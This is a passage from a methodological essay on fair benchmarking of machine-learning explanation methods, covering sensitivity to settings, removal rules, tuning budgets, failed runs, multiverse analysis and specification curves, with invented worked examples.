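One benchmark tested whether settings matter, but only for three of the top methods: Expected Gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. It compared three settings of each on ImageNet, and most statistical tests found no significant change. The exception was the noise level in Expected Gradients, which affected both robustness and complexity. The results suggest that these top methods' scores are fairly stable, but they can't show whether a method near the bottom of the ranking had a bad setting.

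### Do results carry over between datasets?

Gevaert and colleagues compared methods on datasets ranging from small images of digits to large photographs. Two of the methods were DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP, which averages DeepLIFT over several reference images and takes more computation. On ImageNet, DeepSHAP did better on 60–80% of images for most scores. On CIFAR-10 the two were close, and on MNIST DeepLIFT did better on most images for almost every score. Gevaert and colleagues conclude that users should test methods on their own data.

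LATEC shows a similar reversal between kinds of data. DeepSHAP's mean faithfulness rank is better than DeepLIFT's on images (4.8 against 7.5) but worse on volumes (9.4 against 7.2) and point clouds (8.2 against 5.8).

Klein and colleagues find that rankings usually carry over between datasets of the same kind. The two conclusions are compatible, because digits and photographs differ more than most of the datasets LATEC groups together. But averaging a method's ranks over 11 scores pulls them towards the middle, which makes rankings on different datasets look more alike. Even after averaging, raw attention, which uses a transformer's attention weights directly, has a mean rank of 12 on ImageNet and 7 on retina scans.

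Gevaert and colleagues used a small network for the digits and two larger ones for the other datasets, so their results can't show how much of a reversal comes from the images and how much from the network.

They also compared three removal rules: the dataset's average colour, random values and blurring. On ImageNet, the correlation between two versions of the same score ranged from 0.54 to 0.92. They conclude that the rules give largely redundant information and recommend choosing one in advance. However, they calculated these correlations across images for each method separately, which doesn't test whether the rules rank the methods alike. Here is an invented example with three images, where lower scores are better:

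| | Average colour | Blurring |
|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.4, 0.7, 1.0 |
| Method B | 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 |

The correlation between the two removal rules is 1 for both methods, because the same images get low scores each time. But A scores better than B on every image with the average colour and worse on every image with blurring. The 40 versions of pixel flipping in Blücher and colleagues' study are better evidence on whether the removal rule changes the ranking of methods, and there it did.

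### A benchmark that checks its own settings

IDSDS divides an image into patches, deletes one patch at a time and records how much the class score drops. It then calculates Spearman's ρ between these drops and the total heatmap value in each patch, and averages the result over images.

Like F-Fidelity, IDSDS first fine-tunes the network on images with randomly placed patches missing. Hesse and colleagues replace one patch with the dataset's average colour in half of the training images. Fine-tuning a ResNet-50 this way took about seven hours. It raised accuracy on whole images from 76.1% to 76.9%, and accuracy with the most damaging patches missing from 41.9% to 54.0%. Strictly, the benchmark results apply only to the fine-tuned network.

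Hesse and colleagues found similar rankings with 16 and 64 patches. On their conference poster, they also report consistent results across training seeds and baseline images. Varying the seed and the baseline image is a more relevant check than adding datasets, because the extra training and the baseline image are the main choices in this test.

But a stable result can still be narrow in scope. An occlusion heatmap made with the same patches and fill would get a perfect IDSDS because it would consist of the same score drops that the test measures. Hesse and colleagues also acknowledge that they test only single patches. If a network can recognise a dog from either its head or its tail, deleting only one of them may barely lower the network's score. They argue that every explanation has to simplify the model and that no single simplification is correct.

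They also tested several versions of the same method separately, such as heatmaps with raw values and heatmaps with absolute values. Raw values often did better than absolute values, contrary to earlier work. LATEC fixes a similar choice by keeping only positive values for every method, which may affect its ranking.

### Counting the cases that remain

If a change to an image alters the predicted class, a faithful heatmap should change too. FASS therefore compares heatmaps only when the prediction stays the same, and it reports the share of cases it keeps. It tests five changes, which are a 15-degree rotation, a 20-pixel shift, increased brightness, added noise and JPEG compression. The overall score averages structural similarity, rank correlation and the overlap between the 100 highest values in each heatmap.

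| Method | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.722 | 0.717 | 0.671 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.457 | 0.540 | 0.444 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.429 | 0.494 | 0.426 |
| LIME | 0.332 | 0.368 | 0.320 |

LATEC ranks Expected Gradients, also called GradientSHAP, first for robustness on images, ahead of Grad-CAM and integrated gradients. FASS ranks it behind both. FASS uses larger image changes and different scores, and it gives GradientSHAP a single baseline of zeros instead of a range of baselines. Two papers can therefore report opposite results for a method of the same name without either being wrong.

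The published figures show that some of the results rest on a very small share of cases. On average, the model kept its prediction in 34.5% of cases after noise and 30.9% after rotation, but in only 1.0% after JPEG compression, 0.8% after brightening and 0.1% after shifting. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar acknowledge that their comparison of geometric with other changes is therefore mainly one of rotation with noise. Most benchmarks don't give readers enough information to notice when results rest on so few cases.

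The shares also contradict each other. The paper gives an average of 63.3% for ImageNet, but even the highest shares recorded for the five changes average only 41%. It also reports that every condition had at least 553 remaining pairs, although shifting left at most 0.6% of cases, or 240 of the 40,000 ImageNet images. A small shift changed nearly every prediction, which is surprising and may point to an error in how the images were processed. For COCO, the researchers gave each network a new final layer and apparently didn't train it, so those predictions may be almost arbitrary. Grad-CAM's lead is large enough that it may remain after corrections, but the exact scores are not yet very reliable.

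LIME's low score may also come from variation between its runs. FASS uses LIME's default superpixel algorithm, Quickshift. In Telnoff and colleagues' document experiment, repeated runs with Quickshift agreed poorly even on the same unaltered page. Running LIME twice on each original image would show how much of its instability is unrelated to the image changes.

### Gaps that recur

The same omissions appear across benchmarks of very different explanation methods:

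| Gap | Example |
|---|---|
| Copied default settings | FASS keeps LIME's default superpixels, and data-attribution benchmarks largely keep the original papers' settings. |
| More work on one method than on its rivals | Arad and colleagues reran and filtered their SAE features but copied most rival scores from AxBench. |
| One removal rule | The MIB benchmark scores every circuit with activity from a partner prompt. |
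| Failures dropped | CEL reports short distances for AReS, which succeeded for only 17% of people in the census data. |
| Only the seed varied | *Inpainting Insights* ran LIME and two variants ten times each with the same superpixels. |
| Averages without spread | FASS gives mean scores alone, and LATEC drops the standard deviation when it ranks methods separately for convolutional networks and transformers. |

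Unequal tuning is probably the hardest gap to detect, because readers would have to know how many settings were tried for each method. The example from Arad and colleagues is not purely a case of unequal tuning, since filtering features is part of the method they propose.

Studies can also drop cases for reasons other than a failed search. Hesse and colleagues point to an earlier heatmap study that scored only the 250 images its network classified correctly with the most confidence. It did this to make different networks comparable, but those images may not represent the rest.

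### When fixed settings are reasonable

Benchmark builders can defend fixed settings because they make results comparable and limit the computation needed. If every new method used its own removal rule, readers couldn't compare its score with earlier ones. This argument works well for test settings that define the question. IDSDS fixes the patches and the fill, so its ranking shows which methods best predict the effect of deleting one patch. Changing the fill might change the ranking, but that wouldn't make the original result wrong, as long as the paper limits its claim to the question those settings define.

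Benchmarks that keep each method's default settings can also be informative. In the questionnaire by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 53% of respondents chose a method partly because it was easy to implement or well documented, and 47% because it was popular. Many such users may never change the defaults, so they benefit from knowing how a method performs with them. These results support claims about the default version of a method, but not about the method in general.

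The argument is weakest for solvers. A fixed sample count makes the amount of computation comparable but not the accuracy. With ten samples each, for example, LIME and Kernel SHAP may both be far from the quantities they are meant to estimate.

Limited computing power is a good reason to test few settings when each one requires training another model, as with the dictionary size of a sparse autoencoder, but it is a weaker reason for heatmaps. FASS computed about 6.4 million explanations, nearly 20 times as many as LATEC. With 1,000 images per dataset, one full pass through its methods, networks and image changes would have taken 240,000 explanations, so the same total would have covered about 26 settings of each method. The averages would have been less precise, but for noise and rotation probably still precise enough to detect gaps as large as Grad-CAM's lead.

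Trying new test settings often takes even less computation, because researchers can rescore existing heatmaps. Klein and colleagues have published all 326,790 of their heatmaps, so anyone can rescore them with another removal rule to check LATEC's faithfulness rankings.

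## What a fair comparison has to vary and report

Published benchmarks leave many choices fixed, but a fair comparison doesn't need to treat every choice the same way. The table groups the eight cases by whether the most influential choice changed the answer's accuracy, the question it addresses, or only the metric used to score it.

| Case | Choice with the largest effect | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
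| Image heatmaps | How LIME divides the image | The question |
| Shapley values | Removal rule; with few samples, the sample count | The question; accuracy |
| Pixel flipping, 40 versions | Removal rule and number of segments | The yardstick |
| Pixel flipping, settings chosen by search | Noise or blurring as the fill | The yardstick |
| Training-data attribution | Regularisation strength | The question, and accuracy if the solver stops early |
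| Counterfactuals | Which features may change; whether failed searches count | The question; the yardstick |
| Circuits | What replaces the removed parts | The question in the search, the yardstick in the test |
| Sparse autoencoders | Sparsity level; for single features, the seed | The question; which of several answers training finds |

The middle column is partly a judgement because few studies measured every choice on the same scale, and any effect depends on the range of settings tried.

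More computation can settle only disagreements about accuracy. If the question changes, a paper has to state which question it addresses. If the metric changes, readers need to see how the methods rank under each version.

### Solvers and failed runs

Every solver needs a stated convergence criterion for deciding when more computation would no longer change the answer, for example that doubling the number of samples changes the result only slightly. The ranking of methods should also stop changing as computation increases, because small errors can swap two methods with nearly equal scores.

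A wrong answer can also meet the criterion, as with path-dependent Tree SHAP. The paper should therefore run a second solver for the same target quantity or, better, compare the first with exact answers on small problems. Small problems tend to be easier, so testing several sizes helps show whether the error grows.

Papers also need to count failed runs. Nießl and colleagues found that many benchmark authors don't report how they handled them, and knew of no guidance on the matter. In the survival study they re-analysed, one score runs from 0 for perfect predictions to 0.25 for random ones. The original rule used the average of the finished runs if a method failed in up to 20% of runs on a dataset, and 0.25 if it failed more often. A method that averages 0.15 would keep that score with 19% failures and drop to 0.25 with 21%. Nießl and colleagues propose a smoother rule:

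score = 0.25 − (0.25 − average of finished runs) × (1 − share of failed runs)

This gives 0.169 and 0.171 for the same two cases. If the finished runs are worse than random, the score is 0.25. The rule needs a score for a useless answer, which a random heatmap can supply for pixel flipping. For counterfactuals, the success rate within each distance already counts failures.

### Constraints

Two methods should work under the same constraint wherever both can, such as the same mask area, list of fixed features or number of edges. Researchers should then check that the output meets the constraint, since some counterfactual methods changed a person's age even though they could hold it fixed.

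If one method can't accept the constraint, the paper can report two separate results, one for both methods on the unconstrained problem and one that counts every answer that breaks the constraint as a failure. The second result is more useful to an applicant who needs usable advice, while someone interested only in the search algorithm may prefer the first. A single table that mixes constrained and unconstrained methods doesn't help either reader.

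### Parameters and tuning budgets

A sweep usually starts from the defaults. Wang and colleagues built their search ranges around the values in the original papers. Such ranges are easy to defend but can miss a better value far from the defaults. If the best score falls at the edge of a range, the sweep should extend past that edge. Settings that control the same thing, such as TRAK's regularisation and number of dimensions, need to be swept together.

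Each method should also get the same tuning budget. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, propose a way to make the budget visible. Researchers try settings at random and then estimate, from the scores they already have, how good the best of n trials would be on average:

expected best of n = Σ v × [P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ]

The sum runs over the different scores v that occurred. P(V ≤ v) is the share of trials that scored v or less, and P(V < v) is the share that scored less than v. The bracketed term is the probability that v is the best score among n random draws from these trials.

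Suppose that under five random settings, a steady method scores 40, 41, 42, 43 and 44, and a sensitive method scores 30, 35, 40, 45 and 50.

| Number of trials | Steady method | Sensitive method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.0 | 40.0 |
| 2 | 42.8 | 44.0 |
| 5 | 43.6 | 47.9 |

The steady method is better for someone who will try only one setting, and the sensitive method for anyone who will try more. Dodge and colleagues found a real case of this when they sorted sentences from film reviews into five grades. Logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, had the higher expected accuracy with fewer than about ten trials, and a convolutional network did with more. Readers who saw only the best result from 50 trials would choose the network, even if they could run only five.

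The last row of the table is slightly too low. The best of the five sensitive scores is 50, but the formula assumes draws with replacement, which sometimes miss the best trial. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) criticise this bias in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* and derive an unbiased estimator. However, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) compared three estimators in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* and found that the two biased ones led to the fewest wrong conclusions about which model was better. Either kind of estimator seems good enough for a comparison if both methods have many more than five trials.

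The formula assumes random search, so it doesn't apply to settings that somebody tuned by hand. A paper should also report computing time, because the number of trials can be a poor measure of computation. One trial of Kernel SHAP may take thousands of model calls, while one gradient heatmap may need only one forward and backward pass.

Giving two methods the same number of random trials is fair in one respect, even if one has many more parameters. After n trials, the chance that the next one beats them all is 1/(n + 1) for either method, or about 5% after 20 trials. The possible gain may still be larger for one of them. *Practical, Utilitarian Algorithm Configuration* (Graham, Rojas Velez and Leyton-Brown, 2025) offers a stricter standard for tuning the solvers of logic problems. Its procedure limits both how far the chosen setting can be from the best one sampled and the chance that a new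 random setting would beat that best one. Instead of using equal trials, a comparison could tune both explanation methods until they meet the same limits.

Researchers should choose settings on one set of inputs and compute the final score on another, because the best of many scores is partly due to luck. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest between AI agents for industrial maintenance. The organisers took each team's best public entry, scored on 11 tasks, and tested it on 11 hidden ones. In the planning track, the average score fell from 54.0 to 42.7, though luck is only one possible cause because the hidden tasks also involved new types of equipment. In the execution track, the correlation between public and hidden scores was −0.13. With only 13 teams, a moderate positive correlation would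 also fit the data, so the paper's conclusion that the public scores carried no signal is too strong.

Testing a tuned explanation method on new inputs may not be enough. If researchers tune a heatmap method on a test that fills removed pixels with grey, the method may become suited to that particular fill. At least one of the final tests should use a removal rule that was not used in the tuning.

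### Test settings and multiverse analysis

Researchers should list the test settings before they see any scores and then show the ranking under each one. An average rank can accompany these rankings but shouldn't replace them.

A fair comparison needs to report results for more than one setting, even if that setting was chosen in advance. Steegen and colleagues (2016) point out in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* that a preregistered result still comes from one combination of choices, so readers can't see whether another reasonable combination would have changed it. A multiverse analysis addresses this by running all the reasonable combinations.

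Steegen and colleagues use the example of a study of 275 women that linked religiosity to fertility and relationship status, with a p-value of 0.012. They listed five choices in preparing the data, such as which days of the menstrual cycle count as fertile, and found 120 consistent combinations of reasonable options. Only seven of these combinations gave a p-value below 0.05.

In a follow-up study of 502 women, a similar link with social attitudes was significant in 49% of 210 combinations. Most of the disagreement came from how the analysis classified women who gave one ambiguous answer, "dating or involved with only one partner". The link was almost always significant if the analysis counted them as single, and almost never if it counted them as in a relationship. Steegen and colleagues suggest asking a clearer question rather than averaging over both codings. Similarly, if a ranking of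 heatmaps depends on whether removed pixels turn grey or blurry, researchers need to decide what they mean by "removed".

Nießl and colleagues adapted the idea to benchmarks. They drew a map on which two versions of a benchmark lie close together if they rank the methods similarly. The performance measure and the selection of datasets affected the rankings most. The remaining choices made much less difference with one of the two measures than with the other, so the effect of one choice depended on another. To guard against favouritism, they also recommend hiding the methods' names behind neutral labels until the analysis is finished.

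### What to ask of a paper and of a benchmark

A paper that introduces one method can't run every check. A benchmark should do more, because many later papers will rely on its ranking.

| | Any paper | A benchmark, in addition |
|---|---|---|
| Solver | Stopping rule, convergence check, failures out of all attempts | A second solver and exact answers on small problems |
| Constraint | One matched constraint, or separate results | Several levels of each constraint |
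| Parameters | Equal tuning budgets, with separate inputs for the final score | Joint sweeps and the expected score at each budget |
| Test settings | Two or three chosen in advance, with a ranking for each | The full grid, with scores for every input |

Publishing the scores for every input lets other researchers recompute the averages, exclude failures by a different rule or add their own settings. Authors who can't run even the checks in the middle column can still narrow their claim to "A scored higher than B at the default settings", which doesn't require a sweep.

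### A worked grid

In an invented example, heatmap methods A and B each look for the region whose blurring most lowers the classifier's output. The paper introducing A compares them with two solvers, a quick one that stops after 100 steps and a slower one that runs until the mask stops changing. The mask may cover 5% or 20% of the image, and the test blurs the marked region lightly, moderately or strongly. The score is the fall in the predicted probability, in percentage points, so higher is better. Each cell gives A's score, B's score and the gap between them.

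| Solver | Mask | Light blur | Medium blur | Strong blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 5% | 33, 30 (+3) | 43, 38 (+5) | 49, 48 (+1) |
| 100 steps | 20% | 45, 46 (−1) | 56, 55 (+1) | 61, 64 (−3) |
| Converged | 5% | 34, 39 (−5) | 44, 45 (−1) | 50, 53 (−3) |
| Converged | 20% | 46, 55 (−9) | 57, 62 (−5) | 62, 69 (−7) |

At the default setting of 100 steps, a 5% mask and medium blur, A leads by 5 points. A paper with one score per method would report only that lead. But A wins only 4 of the 12 cells and B wins 8, and A trails by 9 points in its worst cell. The default is also A's best cell, so a reader should want to know how it was chosen.

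To find the effect of a choice, we average the gap over all cells that share an option. The average gap is +1 with 100 solver steps and −5 after convergence, a difference of 6 points. It is 0 with 5% masks and −4 with 20% masks, a difference of 4 points. It is 0 with medium blur and −3 with light or strong blur.

The effect of blur strength depends on the number of steps. Going from light to strong blur moves the gap 2 points towards B with 100 steps, but 2 points towards A after convergence. These shifts cancel in the averages, so light and strong blur look equivalent there.

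The solver matters most, and it is the only choice here that affects accuracy. Running to convergence raises A's scores by 1 point and B's by 5 to 9, so B scored low at 100 steps mostly because it hadn't converged. After convergence, B wins all six cells. This is stronger evidence than 8 out of 12, which gives unconverged and converged results equal weight.

The tuning was unequal too. A was tuned over 20 smoothness weights, while B used its published default. Suppose we now try 20 weights for B on separate images, and the best one adds 4 points to B's score in every cell. A's lead in the default cell shrinks to 1 point, and B wins the other 11 cells. If a new sample of images typically moves a gap by up to 2 points, the gaps in 2 of the 12 cells are too small to decide a winner, and B wins the other 10.

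The data then support this conclusion: "On this classifier and these images, with equal tuning, B scored 5 to 13 points higher than A at convergence, across two mask sizes and three blur strengths. With 100 steps and 5% masks, the methods were within 3 points of each other." They don't support "A explains better", and they support "B explains better" only for this kind of test.

### Specification curves

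A specification curve shows such a grid in one picture. It sorts the results from lowest to highest and marks below each one which options produced it. Here are the 12 gaps before the extra tuning:

| Gap | −9 | −7 | −5 | −5 | −3 | −3 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +3 | +5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Converged | ● | ● | ● | ● | | ● | | ● | | | | |
| 20% mask | ● | ● | | ● | ● | | ● | | | ● | | |
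| Medium blur | | | | ● | | | | ● | | ● | | ● |

The first row of dots stops where the gaps turn positive, so a reader can see at once that A never wins after convergence.

Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015) introduced the method in *Specification Curve* by applying it to a disputed claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. They found 1,728 reasonable ways to analyse the data. The estimates ranged from one death fewer to 12 more. Most had the predicted sign, but only 37 were statistically significant.

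The last step of their method jointly tests the whole curve. They shuffle the names among the hurricanes, so that names can't have any effect, and rerun all 1,728 analyses. Repeating this many times shows how often chance alone would produce a curve as extreme as the real one.

A comparison of explanation methods A and B could use a similar test. For a random half of the images, researchers would swap the scores of A and B in every cell of the grid, then recompute the curve. This avoids treating the settings as an independent sample, because only the images are random. The result would still apply only to the settings in the grid.

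### Reporting 72 settings in a few lines

A paper can report a large grid of settings in little space. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (Karasan, 2026) studied parallel analysis, which counts the main directions in which a language model's internal activity varies. The method keeps the directions that vary more than they would in shuffled copies of the data. Karasan rotated the model's internal coordinates in ways that leave its output unchanged, and checked whether the count stayed the same. At the original setting, the count changed for a median of 87% of texts across four pairs of a model and a text collection.

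Karasan then varied the number of shuffled copies (three options), the cut-off for keeping a direction (three), the rule for counting (two) and the choice of layers (four), which makes 72 settings. The rate stayed between 0.86 and 0.99. One sentence reports this range, and a short table shows the effect of each choice with the others at their original values:

| Choice | Rate of disagreement |
|---|---|
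| 50, 100 or 200 shuffled copies | 0.870, 0.865, 0.865 |
| Cut-off at 0.90, 0.95 or 0.99 | 0.880, 0.870, 0.885 |
| Stop at the first failure, or count all that pass | 0.870, 0.870 |
| Layer at a quarter, half or three quarters of the depth, or the median of the three | 0.925, 0.980, 0.935, 0.870 |

Only the choice of layers makes much difference, and the original setting is near the bottom of the range, so the headline figure was not a favorable choice. Karasan added the grid after the main analysis and says so. The grid covers one rotation per model and tests a single finding instead of ranking methods. A ranking would need the range of the gap between methods and the number of settings in which its sign changes. For A and B before the extra tuning, that would be "+5 at the default, −9 to +5 across 12 settings, negative in 8".

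### Keeping the cost down

The number of combinations grows quickly, but the amount of computation often grows more slowly. In the worked grid, the strength of the blur affects only the test, so each method needs four sets of heatmaps instead of 12. Karasan saved work in a similar way by taking the 50 and 100 shuffled copies from the same set of 200.

When every setting does need a new run, a screening design can find the choices that matter from a small, balanced subset. Leave out light blur, so that each choice in the grid has two options and there are eight cells. These four are enough to estimate all three effects:

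| Solver | Mask | Blur | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 5% | Medium | +5 |
| 100 steps | 20% | Strong | −3 |
| Converged | 5% | Strong | −3 |
| Converged | 20% | Medium | −5 |

Each option appears twice, once with each option of the other two choices. The solver's effect is the average of the last two gaps minus the average of the first two, or −4 − 1 = −5. The same calculation gives −5 for the mask and −3 for the blur. Using all eight cells gives −5 for the solver, −4 for the mask and −3 for the blur. The four-run estimate for the mask is off by one because it includes the interaction between solver and blur, which four runs can't separate from the mask's effect.

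The savings grow with the number of choices. Seven choices with two options each give 128 combinations, but eight well-chosen runs can estimate all seven effects if the choices don't interact. Sixteen runs keep those effects separate from any interaction between two choices. Researchers can then run every combination of the two or three choices with the largest effects.

A screening design is less useful for finding a method's worst case or the share of settings in which it wins. The four runs above leave out the worst of the eight cells, where the gap is −7. To estimate the share, Simonsohn and colleagues suggest using a random subset of the combinations. With 200 random settings, the standard error of the share is at most 3.5 percentage points.

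### Disputed and bad settings

Competent researchers will disagree about which settings belong in the set. *Multicurious* (Short and colleagues, 2026), a guide to multiverse analysis for several fields, notes that such choices are often defensible but rarely have a strong basis in theory. Authors can also add or omit settings selectively. *Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses* (2025) therefore proposes asking a wider group of researchers to supply the options. For a benchmark, that group could include the developers of each method tested.

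A disputed choice doesn't always affect the conclusion, and readers can check whether it does if the comparison reports results for each setting. In the hurricane debate, critics objected to how the original study treated extreme storms and property damage. Simonsohn and colleagues accepted the study's choices on both and found that changing almost any other choice still made the effect non-significant. In the worked grid, someone who thinks 20% masks are too large can ignore half of the cells, and B still wins all three of the remaining cells that were run to convergence. But someone who insists on 100 steps will find A ahead in four of six cells.

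Bad settings and near-copies of the same setting are more serious problems. Suppose A's developers also stop the quick solver at 60, 80 and 120 steps and get the same gaps as at 100. A now wins 16 of 30 cells, or 53%, although the extra runs added no new information. To guard against this, Simonsohn and colleagues require each setting to fit the theory, be statistically valid and not duplicate another. Steegen and colleagues add that if one option is clearly the best, variation across the others is uninformative.

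The contest between industrial agents shows why the share of settings in which a result holds needs careful interpretation. Patel and colleagues recomputed the final ranking under 80 combinations of settings, varying the weight of the execution track and a factor to rescale a text-matching score. The organisers had left that score on a scale of 0 to 1 while the others ran from 0 to 100. The official winner stayed first in 44% of the combinations, but that figure depends on how many values of each setting they tested. It is more informative that correcting the scale alone changed the winner, and so did giving the two tracks equal weight.

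Researchers comparing explanation methods can exclude bad settings with checks that don't depend on which method wins. For example, they can exclude a setting if the solver hasn't converged, or if a removal test scores random heatmaps above explanations known to be correct. They should write down the checks before they compare the methods, and publish the excluded results in an appendix with the reason for each exclusion.
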